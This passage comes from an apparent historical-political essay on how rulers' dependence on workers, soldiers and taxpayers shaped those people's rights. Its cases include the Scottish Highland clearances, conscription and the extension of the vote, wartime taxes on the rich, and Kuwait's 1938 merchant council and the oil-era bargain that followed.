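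Planters still depended on Black families to grow most southern cotton. These families farmed planters' land for wages or a share of the crop. Planters therefore had a reason to want them out of politics. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that southern employers used the courts and local law enforcement to coerce workers both before and after the war. Vagrancy laws made it risky to be without a job, and other laws punished people who broke labour contracts or recruited workers to leave the state. A sheriff who needed Black votes to keep his office would have been less willing to enforce these laws.

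Planters in the British West Indies had faced the same problem since full emancipation in 1838, because former slaves could settle on unused land rather than work for low wages. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler present a model in which planters lobby the government to evict or jail these farmers, because people without their own land have to accept worse terms. They use records from 14 sugar islands up to 1913 to study how planters' power affected wages and imprisonment.

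Outsiders had also stopped needing Black southerners. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let federal officials supervise elections, but the Senate dropped it the following year. From 1897 to 1911 the Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress with very few southern seats, so they no longer needed Black votes in the South. The federal government had no large war for which it needed Black soldiers.

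For generations, southern employers needed Black workers while Black people were denied political rights, as in South Africa. Black southerners could leave, however, and many did from about 1915, when the First World War cut immigration from Europe and northern factories needed workers. Those who reached northern cities could vote, and politicians there began to compete for their support. Most who stayed in the South could not vote freely until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. By then machines were picking most American cotton. The civil rights movement and its northern allies won that law, but planters who no longer needed so many workers may have had less reason to fight it.

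## The Scottish Highlands after chiefs stopped needing fighting men

Southern planters needed Black workers for most of the time they kept them from voting. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands, by contrast, stopped needing many of their tenants, first as fighters and later as soldiers and labourers, and evicted thousands of them. The tenants who remained won legal security on their land in 1886, although landlords had found no new use for them.

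### What tenants received for fighting

The Earl of Selkirk, a Lowland landowner, described the old system in an 1805 book, which Electric Scotland reproduces as *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*. He wrote that before 1745 the law was too weak in the Highlands to protect anyone, so a landowner's safety depended on how many men would defend him. Landowners let farms at low rents, and their tenants fought when called on. When a stranger asked one chief what rent his estate produced, the chief answered that it could raise 500 men.

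Chiefs gave larger farms to relatives and other gentlemen, known as tacksmen, who served as officers and sublet much of the land to poorer families. Each extra family meant another fighter, so chiefs and tacksmen divided the land until it held almost as many people as it could feed.

Tenants believed that they could pass on their farms as long as they paid the usual rent and did the usual service, but The Herald's *The Scottish Clearances*, a review of a book by the historian T. M. Devine, notes that Scots law had no principle of heritable tenancy. A chief could remove a man who refused to fight, but if he removed many, he could be left with too few men to stop his neighbours from robbing him. The tenants' security therefore depended on the chief's need for fighting men. They had no political rights, since fewer than 3,000 men in all Scotland could vote in county elections in the 1780s.

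Highland chiefs were already fighting less before 1745. *Military Recruiting in the Scottish Highlands 1739-1815* (Mackillop 1995) points out that the last battle between clans took place in 1688, and that large areas saw no pitched battle between 1715 and 1745. The Duke of Argyll's estate began to reorganise its tenancies in about 1737.

### After Culloden

In 1745 several clans joined a rebellion to restore the exiled Stuart family to the throne. The government's army defeated them at Culloden in April 1746, then disarmed the Highlands and stationed troops there. Parliament passed the *Heritable Jurisdictions (Scotland) Act 1746*, which abolished the private courts in which chiefs and other lords had judged people on their land, compensated the owners and returned their powers to the Crown.

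The *Tenures Abolition Act 1746* ended ward holding, a form of tenure under which landowners had originally owed military service to the Crown or a greater lord. Most ordinary tenants did not hold land this way, but another section of the Act freed them from any service not specified in a written agreement.

After 1745, a chief no longer needed armed followers for protection and could not use them to raid his neighbours. According to Selkirk, rents rose slowly at first because older chiefs still valued their people's attachment, but their heirs cared less about it. Selkirk also thought that tenants were in a weaker position even where rents stayed low. Previously, a chief had needed their goodwill for his own safety, which restrained him. Now they depended on his generosity, and the only important thing they could offer him was recruits for the British army.

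### Land in return for recruits

The government had learned from the rebellion how many men Highland landlords could raise. Britain was at war for 43 of the 78 years up to 1815, and ministers gave these landlords an unusually large share of the commissions to form new regiments. According to Dziennik's *The Fatal Land* (2015), more than 12,000 Highland soldiers were recruited for the Americas alone.

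A landlord who raised a regiment could gain an officer's pay, posts for his relatives and more patience from his creditors. Mackillop therefore treats recruiting as a business rather than a survival of clan loyalty. Landlords paid for recruits partly by promising that their families could keep or receive land:

| Landlord and regiment | How long the family could hold the land |
|---|---|
| Maclaine of Lochbuie, on Mull | 5 years |
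| Sutherland estate, home-defence regiment | 5 years |
| Sutherland estate, 93rd Regiment | 7 years |
| Lord Macdonald, 76th Regiment (1778) | For life, if they paid the rent |
| Lord Macdonald, a home-defence regiment | 3 years, or 5 if the soldier agreed to serve in Ireland |

Many landlords kept these promises, but most of the promises covered only a short period. Large evictions in Sutherland began in 1807, when the seven-year leases ran out. Lord Macdonald broke his 1778 promise by moving families off the farms for which they had supplied soldiers, though he let them stay on his estate.

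Tenants benefited considerably while landlords still needed them as soldiers. On Lord Seaforth's Lochalsh estate, where many had enlisted, tenants paid £1,299 a year for land that his advisers valued at £1,800 a year. If that valuation was right, he was giving up more than a quarter of the possible rent, but Mackillop suspects that the advisers inflated it to attract a buyer. In 1777 the Duke of Gordon, who expected to raise men, decided against letting farms to Lowland sheep farmers.

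Landlords also threatened tenants to get recruits. In 1799 tenants in Sutherland agreed among themselves to refuse to provide recruits, but became more willing after the estate's manager mentioned sheep farming. The Countess of Sutherland wrote that if the men would not enlist, they need no longer be considered "any advantage over sheep or any useful animal". Tenants on Mull did better in 1795, when 71 of them said they would leave their farms rather than give Maclaine of Lochbuie any men. He could not afford to lose so many rents at once, and nine years later tenants were still on those farms.

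Some of the poorest people gained land. In 1778 servants and cottars, who had little or no land, made up 23 per cent of the men on the Atholl estate but 48 per cent of its recruits. On several estates the families of such recruits then claimed holdings, which landlords often took from established tenants. Mackillop thinks these claims helped to create crofts, the small individual holdings that replaced many shared farms.

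From the late 1790s the government relied more on nationwide compulsory service, which made private regiments less useful to it and less profitable for landlords. In 1802 the Sutherland estate banned further promises of land. Selkirk wrote in 1805 that tenants had learnt from their neighbours' experience that supplying recruits could delay eviction but not prevent it.

### Kelp and the cost of leaving

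Landlords on the west coast and in the Hebrides still needed people, as labourers to make kelp, the ash of burnt seaweed, which soap and glass makers used as an alkali. War with France reduced foreign supplies, and the price of kelp rose to about £20 a ton. Gathering and burning the seaweed took a great many workers for a few weeks each summer. Landlords moved families from inland farms to crofts by the sea, often too small to live on, so that the families had to earn wages from kelp.

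Selkirk argued that landlords paid for this crowded workforce by letting land far below its value. The tacksmen and others who managed the work gained the most, because a crowded population kept wages down and the landlords bore the loss of rent.

Emigration to North America revived in 1801, and landlords tried to stop it. The Highland Society, which represented them, campaigned for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which set minimum space and food on emigrant ships. The Society had asked for 7 pounds of meat a week for each passenger, even babies, and Parliament settled on 3. Selkirk pointed to a survey in which Highland farming families ate less than 5 pounds a year. The fare to Canada rose from £3 or £4 to £10 or more in some cases, according to an online article on the *Passenger Vessels Act 1803*.

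Selkirk belonged to the Highland Society, but he was not a neutral witness, because he took emigrants to Canada in 1803. He reported that many people were delighted that the Passenger Vessels Act would leave poorer tenants at their landlords' mercy. Mackillop thinks the army helped persuade Parliament to pass it. The Society's last report put the need for soldiers and sailors first among its reasons for restricting emigration and played down kelp, and war with France had resumed a month before the Act passed.

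Because landlords wanted these tenants' labour, they gave them somewhere to live, but they also had a reason to stop them leaving, as in Domar's account of Russian serfdom. A family that could not afford the fare could not bargain for better terms by threatening to emigrate.

### Sheep, evictions and famine

Peace in 1815 brought thousands of soldiers home and let foreign alkali, which competed with kelp, back into Britain. The price of kelp had fallen below £5 a ton by about 1830, and cattle prices fell too. Sheep farmers could pay higher rents than small tenants and employed only a few shepherds. According to Cameron's *The Highland Clearances* (2015), landlords had mainly moved people from shared farms to crofts until 1815. Devine (1987) finds that after about 1820 landlords increasingly tried to remove people from their estates altogether.

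The Sutherland estate carried out the best-known evictions between 1807 and 1821. Historians commonly estimate that it moved 6,000 to 10,000 people from inland valleys, mostly to crofts on the coast, to make way for sheep. In 1813 tenants in Kildonan protested that their brothers and sons were fighting Napoleon. They chose a pensioner of the 93rd Regiment to present their petition, hoping to remind the Countess of what her family owed them, but they still lost their farms.

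Landlords who had campaigned against emigration now wanted help with it. Auer's *Scotland and the Scots, 1707-2007* describes how they began to call Highlanders "redundant" and pressed the government to lift the 1803 restrictions, which it did in 1827.

Many crofters had come to live mainly on potatoes, and blight destroyed the crop in 1846 and damaged it for several years afterwards. Charities, landlords and the government provided enough food to prevent deaths on the scale of Ireland's. But official attitudes to emigration had changed since a famine in 1784, when the government spent £17,700 on relief, partly to keep Highlanders from leaving. In 1851 Parliament offered landlords cheap loans to send Highlanders abroad.

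Sir James Matheson, who had made a fortune trading in China before he bought the island of Lewis, paid for 3,200 people to go to Canada and Australia between 1851 and 1853, according to Genealogy SA's *Scottish Migration Factsheet*. A society founded in 1852 helped about 5,000 more Highlanders reach Australia, provided their landlords paid a third of the fare. One landlord wrote that it would be insane to miss this chance of "getting rid of our surplus population".

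### Population, debt and prices

Most historians put more weight on economic pressure than on the end of clan warfare. Richards, in *The Highland Clearances*, treats the evictions as one of many attempts to solve the problem of keeping a population on poor land, and as part of a wider movement of people out of the European countryside. According to a review in Scottish Left Review, Devine lists similar causes: a rising population, the bankruptcy of the old landowners, the market, and the lack of any workable alternative to livestock farming.

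Evidence from the Lowlands supports their view. Landlords there had not needed private armies for generations, yet Devine's *The Scottish Clearances* (2018) describes how they too removed large numbers of cottars. The dates also matter, because more than sixty years passed between Culloden and the main evictions in Sutherland.

Mackillop's estate records show that landlords accepted lower rents and postponed sheep farming when they wanted recruits. Selkirk thought the last war had delayed the change by seven or eight years on many estates. Tenants probably lost a protection when landlords stopped needing them as soldiers, while debt and the price of sheep gave landlords a reason to evict them. Overcrowding was also partly a result of the landlords' earlier needs. They had divided land to house fighters, recruits' families and kelp workers, and these people remained when the demand ended.

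### The Crofters Act of 1886

Highlanders had often resisted eviction, and Richards disputes the old belief that they submitted quietly. In the early clearances, soldiers or police usually defeated them. Crofters achieved much more in the 1880s. Many on Skye stopped paying rent, occupied land and attacked officers who brought eviction notices. In April 1882, after the arrest of five crofters, a crowd fought the police in the district of Braes. According to ScotlandsPeople, new land reform associations then put crofters in touch with radical politicians, and in 1883 the government appointed a commission under Lord Napier to investigate.

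The Third Reform Act of 1884 gave many crofters the vote, for reasons that had little to do with the Highlands. In the 1885 election they helped elect their own candidates to Parliament. ScotlandsPeople counts four of these MPs, and Hebridean Connections' *Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act, 1886* counts five.

Parliament passed the *Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act 1886* that June, 140 years after Culloden. According to the Scottish Government's *Small landholdings in Scotland*, crofters in seven Highland and island counties gained security of tenure, the right to pass on a croft, fair rents and compensation for improvements. A new commission could fix the rents. Crofters' ancestors had claimed security of tenure by custom, and the Act made it a legal right.

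Neither landlords nor the army had a new need for the Highlanders, who, Mackillop notes, had not been a large part of the army since the 1840s. Even so, the memory of their service helped them. Witnesses told the Napier Commission that landlords had taken sons for the army in return for land and then evicted the parents. The commissioners were keen to hear such evidence, which gave a Liberal government a moral reason to interfere with private property.

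Crofters had other leverage because they could withhold rent, which landlords still wanted, and make evictions hard to enforce. They also gained the vote, and newspapers won them sympathy in the rest of Britain. The government already had a model in the Irish land acts of 1870 and 1881, the second of which was passed during a much larger campaign of rent strikes and violence. It is hard to say how much the vote added to the effect of the protests, since both came within a few years of the Crofters Act of 1886. But the Napier Commission began work before most crofters could vote, so protest had already forced the government to respond.

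The Act mainly protected people who still had a croft. It did not restore the valleys that landlords had cleared for sheep, and it gave little to cottars who had no holding of their own.

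## Mass armies and the vote since 1815

In the century after Waterloo, European governments came to need far more soldiers than Highland landlords had ever supplied, and most of the men who served eventually gained the vote. After 1960 many democracies, like Rome and Han China before them, ended conscription, which had once taken a large share of their young men. No established democracy took back the vote for that reason, but ordinary people may have lost other things, such as high taxes on the rich, generous benefits for veterans and some control over when their country goes to war.

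### Railways and missiles

Before railways, an army had to carry its supplies in wagons or take food from the countryside, so a very large one would soon have starved. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they ran out of food if they stayed still. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that transport did more than patriotism to determine how large armies could be. France first made major use of railways in war during its 1859 campaign in Italy. Trains could eventually supply millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them.

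The three researchers collected figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. These are the averages for years in which the powers were at war:

| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They then looked for sudden changes within each country. After 1859, a great power at war had about two million more men under arms on average, and mobilised an extra 2.1 per cent of its population. They found no such jump after 1789, although many scholars think the French Revolution created the mass army by inventing the "nation in arms".

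After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming effective, the share of the population under arms fell by about two percentage points. A country that can hit distant targets precisely needs fewer soldiers near them, and crowded troops are easy targets. Soviet planners began to worry about this in the late 1970s, because their war plan relied on pushing a mass army quickly across Europe.

The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Governments that expected a war might have built more track for it, which would exaggerate the effect of railways, but Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments which nationalised their railways, often because of military threats, went on to build less track than others. They cite no similar research on missiles. The evidence on missiles is also weaker because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and nuclear weapons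 arrived at around the same time as missiles.

Governments could not afford to pay millions of soldiers a market wage, so they conscripted them. As armies grew, governments also ended the rules that had let richer families buy their sons out of service. Austria made service universal in 1868, Russia in 1874 and France in 1905. Britain, which had relied on volunteers, began conscription in 1916, and the United States followed in 1917.

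### Conscription, war and the vote

Ingesson and colleagues tested whether conscription made governments more likely to give poorer men the vote. They excluded countries where all men could already vote, which left 1,371 country-years (one country in one year). In 47 of these, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985, the country extended the vote to poorer men. They estimated the chance of an extension in any one year, allowing for differences in income, economic growth, urbanisation, land ownership and revenue from oil and minerals.

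| | In peace | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the 11.9 per cent figure differs significantly from the others. If these chances stayed the same every year, men in a conscripting country would wait an average of about 43 years for an extension in peacetime and about eight during a war.

Canada is a clear example. In 1917 its government needed conscripts for the First World War, but conscription was unpopular. Parliament gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses and Indigenous soldiers. Britain abolished its property test for male voters in February 1918, two years after it began conscription. Ingesson and colleagues also cite the German Empire, which let all men over 25 vote in 1871, just after a war with France. This example is weaker because most of the empire's people lived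 in states that had voted under the same rule since 1867.

The study's other results were negative:

- Conscription did not make governments more likely to give women the vote. The researchers expected this, because the countries they studied did not conscript women on any large scale. If they had found a link, something other than military service would probably have explained it.
- Conscription did not make a dictatorship more likely to become a democracy, even just after a war. A king could let all men vote and still choose the government himself.
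- Conscription did not protect democracies from coups. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped to carry out Chile's coup in 1973. The researchers think the attitudes of the officers matter more than how an army finds its men.

If conscript armies did not make democracies safer, as the result on coups suggests, then ending conscription should not have put them in more danger.

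The wartime result is less certain than the percentages suggest, because it must rest on a small part of the 47 extensions. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) used worldwide data and found that wartime was no different from ordinary peacetime, and that the size of the armed forces never mattered. He did not test conscription, so his results do not directly contradict those of Ingesson and colleagues. But he concluded that the poorer classes "fought their way into the representative institutions".

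### Fear of revolution

In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen estimated how much the fear of revolution widened the franchise. They counted an event as revolutionary if, for at least a month, two or more armed groups with wide popular support each controlled important parts of the state. They found that one more such event elsewhere in Europe raised the share of people with the vote by just under two percentage points in the short run. The long-run effect was about 33 points, because the franchise changed slowly and tended to stay wide after it had widened.

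They also estimated that each extra event raised the odds of a major reform in the same year by 108 per cent. In western Europe, such reforms happened in fewer than 4 per cent of the years they studied. If the chance in a given year was 4 per cent, one more revolution abroad would have raised it to about 8 per cent.

Politicians sometimes admitted that they were afraid of revolution. When Earl Grey introduced a bill to give more people in Britain the vote in 1831, a few months after a revolution in France, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

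It is hard to tell whether rulers extended the vote because they feared revolution or because they needed soldiers. Aidt and Jensen controlled for whether a country was at war but not for whether it had conscription, while Ingesson and colleagues did not control for revolutions abroad. Each team may therefore have credited its own cause with reforms that the other cause produced. In one of Aidt and Jensen's models, being at war widened the franchise by about four percentage points, but in the other it made no significant difference.

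The end of the First World War is the hardest period to interpret. Many European countries gave more people the vote in 1918 and 1919, when millions of conscripts were fighting or coming home and the Russian Revolution had frightened governments across the continent. Britain's 1918 reform became law during the war, as we would expect if rulers extended the vote because they needed soldiers, but the Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia only three months earlier, so fear of revolution may also have played a part.

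Individual cases are sometimes clearer. Belgium and the Netherlands widened their franchises in 1848, when they were at peace but revolutions had broken out nearby, so fear of revolution is the better explanation. The need for soldiers better explains Canada's extension of the vote in 1917, during the First World War. The negative result on transitions to democracy is also some evidence against the fear explanation, since frightened rulers should have conceded more than the vote. But rulers might have extended the vote to avoid conceding anything else.

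Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016), in *Democracy and International Conflict*, propose a third explanation, in which elites wanted poorer people as voters rather than as soldiers. If everyone pays the same rate of tax, a man on half the average income pays half as much towards a warship as the average person, but it protects him equally well. He will therefore vote for more warships. An elite that gives such men the vote commits the country to higher military spending, which may persuade its rivals to spend less. The evidence comes only from the histories of Britain, France and the United States, so it does little to rule out the other explanations.

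### Voting rights after the draft

Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, France released its last conscripts in 2001 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. Citizens kept the vote in all four countries.

During the Vietnam War the United States could draft men at 18, but most states did not let them vote until 21. Campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 the Twenty-sixth Amendment lowered the voting age to 18. Eighteen-year-olds kept the vote when the draft ended two years later. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after its last call-up, so governments could evidently have other reasons to let young people vote.

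People probably kept the vote partly because governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers. Another reason is that no party stood to gain by taking it away. Former conscripts and their families voted for every major party, and a party that proposed to disenfranchise them would have lost the next election. In contrast, when southern Democrats disenfranchised Black men after 1890, they were removing people who mostly voted for their opponents.

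It may also be too early to be sure. Roman citizens kept electing their magistrates for 180 years after the Senate stopped taxing them, while the American draft ended only 53 years ago.

### Taxes on the rich

Scheve and Stasavage, who also worked on the army data, argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that people support heavy taxes on the rich when these make up for some other unfairness by the state. In both world wars, governments conscripted mostly ordinary men while many owners of capital stayed at home and profited, so campaigners demanded the "conscription of wealth". Scheve told Stanford News Service (*Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*) that before 1914 no country had an income tax rate above 10 per cent or an inheritance tax rate above 15 per cent.

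The vote alone does not seem to have produced high taxes on wealth. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, compared changes in inheritance tax across countries and found very strong evidence that they followed mass mobilisation for war, but little that they followed extensions of the vote. People may therefore lose influence over taxation when their government stops needing them as soldiers, even if they can still vote.

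The top rates of income tax in the United States and Britain rose steeply in both world wars:

| Year | United States | Britain (earned income) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7% | 8% |
| 1918 | 77% | 52.5% |
| 1925 | 25% | 50% |
| 1945 | 94% | 97.5% |
| 1960 | 91% | 89% |
| 1973 | 70% | 75% |
| 1988 | 28% | 40% |

The fall in top tax rates matches the end of conscription less closely. The United States cut its top rate from 91 to 70 per cent in 1964 and 1965, just as it began sending large numbers of conscripts to Vietnam. Britain raised its top rate on earnings to 83 per cent in 1974, long after its last conscripts had finished their service. Margaret Thatcher's government then cut it to 60 per cent in 1979 and 40 per cent in 1988. By 2026 the top rates were 37 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in England, both higher than in 1988, although neither country had brought back conscription.

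According to the Cato Institute's review of *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage found that only mass mobilisation drove top tax rates above 50 per cent. But Congress raised the top American rate from 25 to 63 per cent in 1932, in peacetime, because the Depression had cut the government's revenue. Governments may also have raised rates in wartime more for revenue than for fairness, since they urgently needed money and the rich had plenty of it.

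Another review of *Taxing the Rich*, in EuropeNow, praises the book's graph comparing top tax rates in countries that mobilised for the First World War and countries that did not. The comparison helps to rule out a general trend towards higher taxes as the explanation, but the countries that mobilised also needed more money.

The cuts of the 1980s have several other explanations. High inflation and slow growth in the 1970s had discredited existing policies, the rich could move money abroad more easily, and Thatcher and Ronald Reagan believed that lower rates would encourage people to work and invest. The end of mass armies may have made the cuts easier by weakening an old argument for high rates. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* reports that Scheve and Stasavage expect taxes on the rich to rise again only if supporters find a new argument of this kind.

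### Veterans' benefits and control over war

After the United States ended the draft, Congress closed the existing veterans' education scheme to people who enlisted after 1976 and replaced it with one that required recruits to contribute some of their own money. By 1979 the armed forces were missing their recruiting targets. Congress created a more generous scheme in 1984 and added an even better one in 2008, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Benefits therefore rose when the government had trouble finding volunteers, as the dependence thesis would predict.

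But these benefits now reach far fewer families. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, more than a tenth of the population. In the 2020s the United States has had about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than half of one per cent of the population.

The draft also made Americans more likely to oppose a war. In 1969 the government held a lottery of birth dates to set the order in which young men would be drafted. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found in 2011 that men whose numbers made them more likely to be drafted turned more strongly against the Vietnam War and moved towards the Democrats. Because the numbers were random, the risk of being drafted was very probably the cause. A government that relies on volunteers may therefore find it easier to keep a war going. The United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years, and the protests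 were much smaller than those over Vietnam. However, about 2,400 American service members died in Afghanistan, compared with 58,000 in Vietnam, and the lower death toll alone might explain the smaller protests.

Legislatures kept formal control over war after conscription ended. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution the year the draft ended. The resolution limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval, although presidents have often found ways around it. In 2013, fifty years after the last British conscript left the army, the House of Commons voted against military action in Syria, and the government accepted the result.

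### Conscription returns to Europe

Some European governments have decided that they need conscripts again. Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea. Sweden followed in 2017 and Latvia in 2023. *Von Totalförsvar bis Freiwilligendienst* (Weber, 2026) compares service schemes in several countries and finds that most rely on volunteers but keep the option of compulsion.

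Germany, for example, wants to expand its armed forces from 185,000 to at least 260,000 by 2035, according to Lrytas' *Vokietijos parlamentaras* (2026), a Lithuanian news report. In the report, a German member of parliament says that compulsory service could return in 2027. Since January 2026 Germany has required young men to fill in a questionnaire about serving, and it has raised pay to attract volunteers. It cannot offer them the vote in return because they already have it, but their vote gives them some say in whether conscription returns and on what terms, which most nineteenth-century conscripts did not have.

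The war in Ukraine has shown that precise weapons have not so far removed the need for soldiers. Ukraine has about a million people in its armed forces out of an estimated population of 39 million, a military participation ratio of about 2.6 per cent, which is well above the nineteenth-century average for great powers at war. Machines hold more and more of the front line, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, but partly because Ukraine is so short of infantry. ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), published in October, describes units at half strength and says that Ukraine has too few troops to take full advantage of its drones. In August the head of the president's office said that the country had to mobilise at least 30,000 people a month (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine must mobilize at least 30,000 people per month, Budanov says*).

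Ukrainian men have leverage because so many of them refuse to serve. In March 2026 the defence minister said that about two million were evading service and 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. The government still stops men in the street and sends them to the army, but in June it offered infantrymen higher pay and fixed terms of service. Soldiers who complete a contract can have six months away from duty (The Irish Times, *Ukraine’s army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion*, 2026).

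These men have won better terms but no new political rights. Ukraine postponed the national elections due in 2023 and 2024 because its law forbids them under martial law. Russia, which is not a democracy, uses money more openly to recruit soldiers. *Russia’s overwhelming manpower advantage against Ukraine is starting to wane* (Kent, 2026) describes advertisements offering recruits bonuses of $80,000, more than four times the average annual salary, or $140,000 in debt relief.

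## The Gulf monarchies before and after oil

Governments that ended conscription still relied mainly on taxes on their people's work and spending. The oil monarchies of the Gulf need much less from their citizens, because oil provides most of the revenue, foreigners do most of the work and foreign allies supply much of the defence. The dependence thesis implies that Gulf citizens will have few political rights, and in most of these states they have few. Kuwait was the main exception. From 1963 it had an elected parliament that could block laws and force out ministers, though Kuwait's emirs twice closed it for years and the present one suspended it again in 2024.

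Kuwait is also a good place to study what oil changed, because its merchants won an elected council just before oil revenue arrived.

### The merchants' council of 1938

Before oil, Kuwait's economy depended on pearls and sea trade. The ruling Al Sabah family relied on customs duties and a tax on pearling, so it needed the merchants who owned the boats and financed the voyages. Around 1910, several of the richest merchants moved to Bahrain in protest at new taxes, and Sheikh Mubarak cancelled the taxes to get them back.

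The political scientist Jill Crystal writes in *Kuwait on the eve of oil* (1990) that the merchants had by then become a united elite, with access to the palace through marriage and informal gatherings. Their position worsened between the world wars. Saudi Arabia's ruler embargoed trade with Kuwait for almost two decades, Japanese cultured pearls ruined the market for natural ones, and the Depression followed. Merchants complained about corrupt courts, poor schools and how Sheikh Ahmad, who ruled from 1921 to 1950, shared out the state's revenue. Some of his relatives joined them. Opposition grew after his men publicly flogged Muhammad al-Barrak, who had led a taxi drivers' strike and written graffiti against the sheikh.

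Britain had protected Kuwait since 1899 and controlled its foreign relations. In June 1938 the senior British official in the Gulf, Trenchard Fowle, advised the sheikh to form a council. According to Qatar Digital Library's *Kuwait's Majlis Movement*, Fowle hoped to guide the movement and expected the council only to give advice.

A committee of merchants decided who could vote for Kuwait's 1938 council. Alebrahim (2021), in *The Balancing Powers in Kuwait in the 1938 Majlis Movement*, gives the number of voters as 320 or 150, depending on the source, in a country of some 70,000 people. The council's fourteen members drew up a short constitution, which the sheikh reluctantly signed in July. It made the people's elected representatives the source of all authority, gave the council control of the budget, and required its approval for any treaty or concession. The council then abolished the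 pearl tax, which had supplied a third of the government's revenue, set up a police force, and built three schools.

The council lost British support when it took an interest in oil. It wrote to the oil companies and asked the sheikh to tell them that it would now review their concessions. British officials feared for those concessions and went back to supporting the sheikh. In December 1938 the council demanded control of the state's weapons, and the sheikh dissolved it. Bedouin armed by one of his relatives took over the town.

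A week later, voters chose a second council, which had twenty members and included most of the men from the first. The sheikh offered it a constitution under which it could only advise him. The British agent in Kuwait, Gerald de Gaury, told the sheikh to dissolve the council if it refused, and Alebrahim reports that de Gaury also offered British force in case of unrest. The sheikh closed the council for good in March 1939. His government executed one supporter of the movement and imprisoned several members for years.

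Oil income cannot explain this defeat. Drillers found oil in Kuwait in February 1938, but exports did not begin until 1946, and the sheikh's concession payments were small compared with later oil income. Dubai's merchants also won a council in 1938, and their ruler destroyed it with Bedouin help in March 1939, 27 years before anyone found oil there. Oil did affect events in Kuwait by giving Britain a reason to side with the ruler. Merchants had also lost some leverage because the pearl trade, which the ruler taxed, was already collapsing.

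### A trade of wealth for formal power

When oil money arrived, the ruler no longer needed the merchants' taxes. Crystal (1990), in *State formation and oil*, argues that the two sides reached an unspoken bargain, "a trade of wealth for formal power". The merchants gave up their claim to a share in government, and the ruler made sure they grew rich. The government bought land from them at inflated prices and gave them contracts. Foreign companies had to work through Kuwaiti partners, and the ruling family mostly kept out of the merchants' lines of business.

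Kuwait's earlier rulers had kept their relatives away from power and preferred to rely on merchants and court favourites. In *Kuwait after oil* (1990), Crystal describes how the ruler of the 1950s turned instead to his family, who took over the main government departments, and to the wider population, who received jobs and services. Rulers had once found it hard to govern without the merchants, who now became one of several groups that benefited.

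Nobody wrote the bargain down, so it is hard to distinguish from a simple defeat. The merchants had lost in 1939 and might have stayed out of politics even if the ruler had offered them nothing. Not all of them withdrew. Abdulaziz al-Saqr, the first speaker of the parliament elected in 1963, came from a merchant family that had helped lead the movement of 1938.

Alebrahim objects that Crystal describes the events of 1938 as a contest between sheikhs and merchants and leaves out most Kuwaitis. He calls the other groups "balancing powers" because they could tip the contest either way. Students and young activists supported the council. Many Shi'a of Iranian origin opposed it because they had no seat on it and because it had stopped Iranian immigration and cancelled concessions that employed many of them. Villagers and Bedouin had fought for the Al Sabah for decades and had marriage ties with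 the family.

His evidence is uneven. The council's minutes confirm its measures against Iranians and its reliance on young activists, but they contain almost nothing about villagers and Bedouin. He reconstructs their role largely from interviews and tribal tradition. The secretary whose memoirs describe the Shi'a protests was hostile to the protesters.

Still, his account helps explain how the ruler could defeat people whose money he needed. The merchants had set up a council for themselves, and the people they left out had little reason to defend it. The alliance between the ruler and poorer Kuwaitis therefore began before oil, though oil let him reward them far more generously.

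### What replaced citizens, and what citizens received

Oil still provides more than 90 per cent of the Kuwaiti government's revenue, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025). Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. Wages and subsidies take up about 80 per cent of the budget. Citizens also get free schooling and health care, help with housing, and cheap electricity and fuel. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic food.

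Foreigners do most of the other work. These are approximate shares for the mid-2020s:

| | Foreigners in the population | Foreigners in the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 67–70% | more than 80% |
| Qatar | nearly 90% | about 95% |
| United Arab Emirates | nearly 90% | more than 90% |

The range for Kuwait comes from two recent estimates. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) gives 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute gives 1.55 million among 5.1 million.

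Gulf economies could not run without these migrants, but the migrants have no vote and very few can become citizens, even if they were born in the country. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a worker's right to stay depends on an employer. Some governments have loosened it. Qatar, for example, has let most workers change jobs without their employer's permission since 2020. Kuwait tightened its rules in July 2025 by requiring foreign employees of private firms to get their employer's approval before leaving the country.

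Migrants have little leverage because a government can deport them and recruit others. In 2008 thousands of Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait went on strike over pay as low as $70 a month. The government deported hundreds of them, though it also ordered a minimum wage of 40 dinars, about $150, for cleaners on its contracts. Like the Hessian conscripts and the tenants on Mull, the cleaners won better terms because they were needed, but they gained no say in government.

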